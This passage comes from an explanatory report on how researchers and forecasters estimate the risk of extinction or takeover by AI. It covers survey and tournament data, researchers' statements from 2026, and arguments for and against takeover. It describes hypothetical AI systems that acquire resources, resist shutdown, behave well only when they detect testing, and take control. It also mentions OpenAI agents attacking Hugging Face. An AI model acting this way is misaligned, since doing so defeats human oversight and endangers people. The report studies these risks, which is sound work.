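| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction from every source. This would be evidence against the higher estimates if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, but nobody has shown that this is true over such long periods. The superforecasters also scored higher on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members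 often discuss forecasts, so they may have just known their colleagues well.

The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, so a takeover that left billions alive would not have counted. Several teams argued for low numbers because an AI system would find it very hard to track down everyone in remote places and would have little reason to try. That is a good argument against extinction, but it has little bearing on whether AI systems could take control. The superforecasters' probability of a takeover could therefore be much higher than their 0.38% for extinction.

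Some skilled forecasters give higher estimates. Thirteen forecasters from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in prediction contests, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe from weaker AI.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labor, or that change the world about as much. The table covers only the 78 superforecasters and roughly two dozen AI experts who answered, so its first row differs slightly from the main results.

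| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row, six times in the second and just over twice in the third. Much of the disagreement about this century therefore seems to have been about timing. Many superforecasters doubted that AI would become powerful soon, or thought that any disaster would take longer to arrive. (The last two questions covered extinction from any cause, so the comparison with the first isn't exact.)

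Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, says this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they had been looking for evidence that they were right, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

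Some participants later gave more mundane reasons. The organizers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, and one participant recalled waiting so long for replies that they forgot the details.

The 3% may also be a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and it's hard to say how the dropouts would have answered. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and that may have pulled people without a firm view toward 5%.

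### The institute's expert panel in 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about major risks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what the experts said about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people at today's population) within five years.

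The experts gave answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

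The experts' 10% estimate for an AI catastrophe applies only if AI progress is rapid. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance, and estimated the risk of catastrophe at 10% with it and 2% without it, would put the overall risk at 4%. The panel's actual overall figure could be somewhat higher, since progress could also fall between slow and rapid.

The median ESPAI respondent in December 2024 also said 10%, but for a different outcome. ESPAI's general question has no deadline and does not specify a speed of progress. It covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, including a takeover with few deaths, which the panel's question would not count. An AI-designed virus that killed 15% of humanity would count only for the panel if the survivors recovered. The two questions overlap only in the worst cases, such as sudden extinction, so neither result confirms the other.

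Experts thought AI would account for much of the world's total risk if it progresses rapidly. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100. The institute calculated AI's share of each person's total risk estimate, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. But some experts thought AI would play a part in almost every kind of disaster, so they may have counted as AI risk some nuclear wars or pandemics that others would have attributed to other causes.

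Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. The institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to cause such an event. So superforecasters don't seem to dismiss the dangers of AI in general. Some forecasters argued that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

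The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Forecasting Research Institute's tenth survey, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits. Forecasters predicted that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy.

### What researchers said in September 2026

Two AI researchers gave much more alarming assessments in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on September 9 that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* quotes his post in English on the probability that AI kills all humans: "I personally think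 it is >10% within the next decade."

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He thought the risk from present models was low, but feared that AI systems would soon improve themselves until they became superintelligent.

Other well-known researchers supported them. Paul Christiano had earlier given a 10–20% chance of a takeover in which many or most people die. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It also presents Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as backing the warning.

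| Speaker | Outcome | Time horizon | Probability | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" | Self-improving, superhuman systems |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | Over 10% | Future superintelligence, not present models |
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful" | Not specified in the quoted words |

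Only Hubinger gave a number. Coxon was describing what others believe, and the word "could" fits almost any probability. Christiano's phrase comes closest to describing a takeover, but it doesn't mean that everyone would die, even though the headline presents his statement as support for an extinction warning. Hinton supports the warning, but that doesn't mean he accepts Hubinger's 10% or the ten-year deadline.

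News reports have confused these claims. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says safety researchers at Anthropic put the risk above 10% for "this decade", though the article itself correctly says that Hubinger meant the next decade. The mistake shortens his horizon from 2036 to about 2030. Financial Express was more careful, reporting that the figure was Hubinger's personal view, not an official Anthropic forecast.

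Even in its correct form, Hubinger's estimate is far above the panel's. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the panel gave a 5% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. Hubinger gave at least a 10% chance that everyone dies, in less than half the time, without assuming rapid progress. He works on the problem every day and presumably knows about models that most of the panel has never seen. But he also chose to work on preventing this disaster, so it isn't surprising that his estimate is high.

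Security experts were less alarmed. They told Hall that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight, not panic (*AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

### Why volunteered statements can't be averaged

Hubinger, Christiano and Hinton chose to speak, and reporters selected which of them to quote, so their views shouldn't be treated as a small survey of leading researchers. A survey's organizers decide whom to ask before they know what anyone will say, and then count everyone who answers.

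Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. Twenty of them put the chance of extinction at 30%, and the other 980 put it at 1%, so the average is 1.58%. If only five of the twenty post their estimates online, the average of the public estimates is 30%. If five more of the twenty post theirs, it is still 30%.

The bias could also run the other way, with public statements from AI companies understating how worried their leaders are. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. But he presumably talked more with colleagues who shared his concerns, and only a confidential poll of staff could check his claim.

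The September statements weren't independent of each other either. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reports that Hubinger posted minutes after Coxon and was explicitly replying to him. Christiano and Hinton joined a discussion that was already in the news. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the four had reached the same view separately.

The speakers' statements would be hard to average even if they had been perfectly chosen as a group. "Over 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, "meaningful" has no numerical value, and the statements cover different outcomes and dates.

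The statements show that serious people with inside knowledge hold these views, including one who leads alignment research at a top AI company. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence may be more informative than his percentage, since he is very well placed to know whether a plan exists. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar point. Financial Express reports that he wrote on September 6 that no AI lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed indefinitely.

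### Track records on AI progress

One way to decide whom to trust is to look at how people's earlier predictions turned out.

Conference authors have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In the first ESPAI round, in 2016, they expected AI to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT could already write respectable ones when OpenAI released it in November 2022, so the forecast was roughly three years too late. In later rounds, respondents gave steadily earlier dates for HLMI, which also suggests that they had underestimated progress.

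Early reviews of long-range forecasts tend to make people look too cautious. The same 2016 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling book by 2049. If AI does it in 2030, their error will be clear that year, but if it takes until 2070, nobody can show that they were too optimistic until after 2049. Most errors visible by 2026 are therefore forecasts that put a milestone too late.

The tournament allows a more direct comparison, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. It calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

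| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Neither group did well, since even the experts gave the olympiad result less than a 10% chance. The olympiad question also favors whoever expected fast progress, because the institute could not have settled it in 2025 unless AI had already succeeded.

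The four outcomes all depended heavily on how quickly large language models would improve after 2022, so they aren't four separate tests of judgment. Whether a forecaster was right about the pace of improvement would probably have determined how well they did on all four.

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, experts by a wider margin. Experts may expect more progress in their own fields than outsiders do, which would explain why they were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but not on climate technology.

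Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The questions favored these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer a group's median to any one famous person's estimate.

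### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed another set of predictions, in which 421 people forecast around the start of 2025 how AI would develop that year. Most found the survey through the X account and newsletter of the AI Digest, which explains AI trends. The respondents were unusually worried. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

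| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
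| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

This is an impressive record on the research and mathematics tests, though some people made their forecasts after OpenAI had announced o3, a model that raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%. The worried forecasters overestimated progress on only one of the five tests and expected about half the revenue that the companies reached, which doesn't fit the common criticism that worried people believe the industry's hype.

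The forecasters also underestimated one measure of danger. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it, because its models could give meaningful help to people without expert knowledge. The forecasters thought OpenAI would probably raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own, and it raised both. But they expected public concern about technology to grow far more than it did.

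These results don't show that worried people forecast better than others. The tournament's participants made forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT, for up to three years ahead, while this group forecast one year ahead and knew about the latest models. The survey also had few unworried participants for comparison. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later.

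Superforecasters in 2026 no longer seem more skeptical than experts about how soon AI will become powerful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. Both groups also rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 higher than they had nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them by about half.

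### Does accuracy about progress tell us who is right about extinction?

The tournament's organizers divided participants into four groups by how accurately they had forecast the first few years, then compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower probabilities of extinction than the less accurate ones. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

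The experts were both more worried and more accurate about AI. Accuracy and worry may still have been uncorrelated across participants because the accuracy scores covered all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, where experts had no such advantage. The institute could also have missed a modest correlation, since it had only 169 participants and the answers to its questions often depended on each other, so the result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for judging AI risk.

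A more basic problem is that the two sides made similar short-term forecasts. The institute compared the participants who were most and least concerned about AI and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-term indicators. If two people agree about what will happen by 2025 but disagree about 2100, the events of 2025 can't show who is right about 2100.

Near-term forecasts also mainly test beliefs about whether powerful AI will arrive, not about whether it would cause extinction if it did. Suppose that in 2022 a superforecaster thought powerful AI had a 20% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrived, a 2% chance of causing extinction. Leaving aside disasters from weaker AI, their overall estimate was 0.4%. Recent progress may have persuaded them that powerful AI is 90% likely, but a good score on a mathematics test is little evidence about whether an AI system would harm people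 or whether people could stop it. If they therefore keep the 2% unchanged, their overall estimate rises to 1.8%, which is still below the experts' 3%.

In the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, while the AI experts gave 6% on the same assumption. So if the superforecasters became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their estimate would be about 1%, and most of the gap would remain. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are therefore a good reason to think the superforecasters' original 0.38% was too low, but a much weaker reason to accept the experts' 3%, and weaker still to accept Hubinger's figure.

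Superforecasters' general reputation doesn't settle whose estimates are more accurate either. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but 2100 is about 90 times as far away as 300 days. Superforecasters also learned their skill by forecasting events similar to past ones and soon finding out whether they were right, which isn't possible for extinction from AI.

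Forecasts about harm would be a better test than forecasts about benchmark scores, but the two groups' forecasts may be too close to show which group is better at judging the danger. Both groups think that if AI causes a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, there is an even chance that it happens by 2035. Combined with the 62% and 70% above, this implies about a 31% chance by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

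The next batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. For one of them, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say AGI exists by then, while superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, it would be another sign that superforecasters underestimated how soon powerful AI would arrive, but it would not show how dangerous that AI is.

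## Why do some researchers expect a takeover while others dismiss it?

Researchers who expect an AI takeover and those who dismiss the idea tend to agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about what more powerful future systems would do and whether people could fix mistakes in time. Hearing the argument for expecting a takeover seems to make some newcomers more worried, but skeptics who spent weeks studying it barely changed their estimates.

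*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. On that topic, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, not in their values. Podcast guests aren't typical researchers, and the premises they left unstated are the language models' guesses, so the result is better evidence about the public debate than about AI researchers.

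### The argument for takeover

The argument that persuades most of the worried researchers has four steps:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are far more capable than people and can pursue goals on their own.
2. Training sets those goals imperfectly, so some systems will have goals that nobody intended.
3. Almost any goal gives such a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from shutting it down. This is instrumental convergence.
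4. People will fail to correct the system in time, and it will end up in control.

Someone who rejects any one of these steps can reject the conclusion, at least by this route.

Among computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving until they can modify themselves. LeCun has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they get.

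Many of the 111 AI experts Field surveyed shared LeCun's doubts about current methods. Only 27% agreed that these methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. One respondent wrote that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. That objection has since weakened. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes large advances within a year in how independently AI can work and how much it can speed up AI research. A system that works on a task by itself for hours is pursuing an objective, even if it doesn't want anything in the human sense.

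Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding good results rather than writing its goals line by line. The system can learn the wrong objective because more than one goal can produce those results. A system that has learned to help its users may look just like one that has learned to get high ratings from them, until the second finds a way to get high ratings without helping. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, compares the problem to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food.

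Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reply that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. At the event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin raised the possibility that language models are better at working out what people mean because they learn from human writing. The usual answer is that a system can understand what people want without having that as its goal, and may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much weaker for deceptive systems than for ones that misread their instructions.

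Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to resist the off switch even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun has objected that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, and that machines didn't evolve that way. This doesn't really answer Russell, whose robot has no such urge and is only planning ahead.

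A better objection, from the philosopher David Thorstad, is that even if power is useful for most goals, a system wouldn't necessarily seek enough of it to disempower humanity. The coffee robot may have a reason to avoid being switched off, but it has no obvious reason to take over a government, which would be slow, difficult and risky. Worried researchers can reply that more ambitious goals would give a system reason to seek more power. But then the argument depends on which goals AI systems will have, and instrumental convergence was supposed to make that matter less.

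On the last step, Yampolskiy argues that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would be like writing the most complex software in history with no bugs, then keeping it that way for a century or more. He adds that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. In that case, he wrote, "most people could die".

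LeCun thinks people will be able to correct AI systems as they go. Koçak and colleagues quote his argument that every breakthrough has led to countermeasures in a continuing contest. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

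Both men's arguments have gaps. Yampolskiy gives good reasons to think that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but people rely on many things without a guarantee, and a small risk is very different from 99%. LeCun's comparison to a spam filter is comforting partly because nobody dies when a filter misses a message. If breakthroughs spread quickly, a flaw could also spread quickly to many systems.

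### Are the skeptics unfamiliar with the argument?

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, and the others included about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and fellows of a Cambridge program in AI safety. About 10% responded. Judging by Field's percentages, only about eight respondents were safety researchers, while about 14 worked in industry and 57 were academics.

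Field found that the answers formed two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool. They think it has no goals of its own, people can turn it off, and others exaggerate the risks. Other respondents see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. These clusters are correlations between answers, and many respondents didn't fit neatly into either. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

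The table shows the share who agreed with each statement, then each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
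| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The survey's best-known result, that only 21% "had heard of" the concept, comes from incorrect wording in the abstract. In the detailed results, 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37%, and probably more, had heard of it.

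Of the people who knew the concept, 29% thought that future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, or someone might pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from the same friends.

Unfamiliarity seems to be only a small part of the explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was only -0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The handful of safety researchers probably produced some of that correlation, since knowing these terms is part of their job. In the table, safety researchers and academics gave similar answers about self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts,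 so many people accept something like the idea without knowing its name. The groups disagreed far more about whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three warned about the dangers of technology: an excerpt by Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents became very slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. With 87 people spread over four texts, the experiment could only have detected a large effect, and people can learn only a little from five minutes of reading.

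### What longer conversations do

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had much longer conversations with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The invitation did not mention AI safety, but Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of those invited agreed, and thinks friendly, sociable people who had time or wanted the money were more likely to accept.

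Gates asked the researchers about two steps in the takeover argument, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down. The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed often expected developers to solve such problems as part of their normal work or catch them in testing. Others thought that designers would not choose an objective that created the incentive, or that oversight by people or other AI systems would contain it. Many assumed that governments, companies or society in general already had the problem under control.

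About three-quarters of those interviewed said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI, and 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are high figures for one conversation, though a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean more worry, and some people may have overstated the effect to be polite to an interviewer they liked.

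The Harvard event tested more directly whether the argument changes people's estimates. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after.

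The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to 60–80%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher answer and six gave a lower one.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
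|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

People new to the argument changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if the argument itself persuaded them, since the others had already heard it. But before the talk, people's estimates did not correlate significantly with their familiarity with the argument. If ignorance of the argument were the main reason for low concern, the newcomers should have started out less worried.

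The survey had no control group, so some of the increase could come from people being asked the same question twice or wanting to give the answer they thought was expected. A skeptical speaker might have moved the same newcomers in the other direction. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of them answered both times. Soares and Kestin ran the survey themselves, and nobody has checked whether the change lasted. A better study would randomly assign people to hear a case for takeover, a case against it or a lecture on something else, then ask them again months later.

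### Eight weeks of debate

Unfamiliarity can't explain the skeptics' views in an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute's earlier tournament had failed to bring the two sides closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the experiment included 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the organizers found through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

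The skeptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for questions that might settle their disagreement. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

| Median answer | Skeptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
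| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it excluded a takeover that left a large population and a working economy.

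Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. They also agreed that very capable AI is likely this century, but the skeptics expected much less to follow from it. The skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was centuries after most of them expected it to surpass people at nearly all mental work. They thought that killing everyone would remain hard even for advanced AI, that few systems would develop goals leading to extinction, and that society would respond adequately. Some skeptics still considered a 1% risk high.

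The two groups also started from different precedents. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in long chains of reasoning, which skeptics doubted could predict the future. It's hard to say who is right in general. A long argument has more places to go wrong, but the slow pace of past change is weak evidence about something that has never existed before.

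The organizers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the small amount of movement doesn't show that debate was useless or that people are unusually stubborn about AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents on various topics, only about 34% reported that either side had changed its beliefs. Some of the movement also had causes other than the debate. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

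The skeptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems would change their minds. One of the most useful questions the groups found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the organizers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

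### Friends, careers and money

Perhaps people's views depend less on arguments than on their colleagues, careers or employers. There is some data about colleagues and careers, but very little about commercial motives.

For both groups in the debate study, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not mere conformity. If people whose judgment you trust become more worried, they may have learned something you haven't. But relying on peers can also keep two communities in disagreement for years if each mostly trusts its own members. The participants were also predicting their reactions, which may differ from how they would actually react.

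Researchers' views on the risk vary with their jobs. The safety researchers in Field's survey strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and industry staff leaned slightly toward agreeing. The survey can't show how much of this difference existed before they chose their jobs. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, has said that more senior people in the field usually express more worry, according to Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI s varováním* (2026). Senior people may know more, or the people who care most about the danger may stay longest. Surveying doctoral students before they specialize, and again five years later, would help separate these explanations.

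How interviewees are chosen affects which views the public hears. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies. Of those interviewed, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania reports that Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative because it approached people through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented.

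Critics often suspect that companies encourage such warnings because a product that might end the world sounds impressive, or because they hope to shape regulation. Coxon anticipated this suspicion in his resignation post, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The denial alone is weak evidence, since a marketer would say the same thing. Coxon's decision to leave the whole industry and his accusation that both of his former employers were gambling with people's lives are stronger evidence.

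In her Palisade interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should absolutely distrust her because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

Marketing can't be the original source of the fear. In 2012, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, the conference audiences gave an existential catastrophe an average chance of 18% and 24%. In ESPAI, university researchers, who mostly have no AI product to sell, gave the same median as industry researchers. Commercial or media interests could still affect which fears spread. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the huge reach of Coxon's post partly to the fact that "fear sells" and partly to a year of events that had made the public readier to listen. That helps explain why millions of people read the post, but not why Coxon believed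 what he wrote.

Companies also have a motive to play the danger down, since alarm could bring regulation or scare off customers. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, *Time*). The letter is testimony from insiders, but it doesn't measure how common it is for companies to hide dangers. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated. That fits a motive to play the danger down better than it fits the marketing motive, but 14 people are far too few to settle the question. The two motives could also partly cancel out, so equal medians in ESPAI don't prove that money has no influence on what researchers believe.

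## How do survey numbers change as they are repeated?

People who repeat survey results about AI risk usually copy the number correctly but often misstate what it measures. They turn "extinction or disempowerment" into "kills us all", or describe conference authors as the researchers behind the leading AI companies. Some of these mistakes overstate researchers' fear, and others understate it.

### How 162 answers became "half of AI researchers"

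In the 2022 round of ESPAI, 162 people answered the loss-of-control question, with a median of 10%.

*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) reported the result in *The New York Times*. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin) collects two other versions, one from Tristan Harris's website and one from an article by Max Tegmark in *Time*.

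| Version | Who gave at least 10% | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Half of 162 conference authors | Extinction or similar disempowerment | People's inability to control advanced AI |
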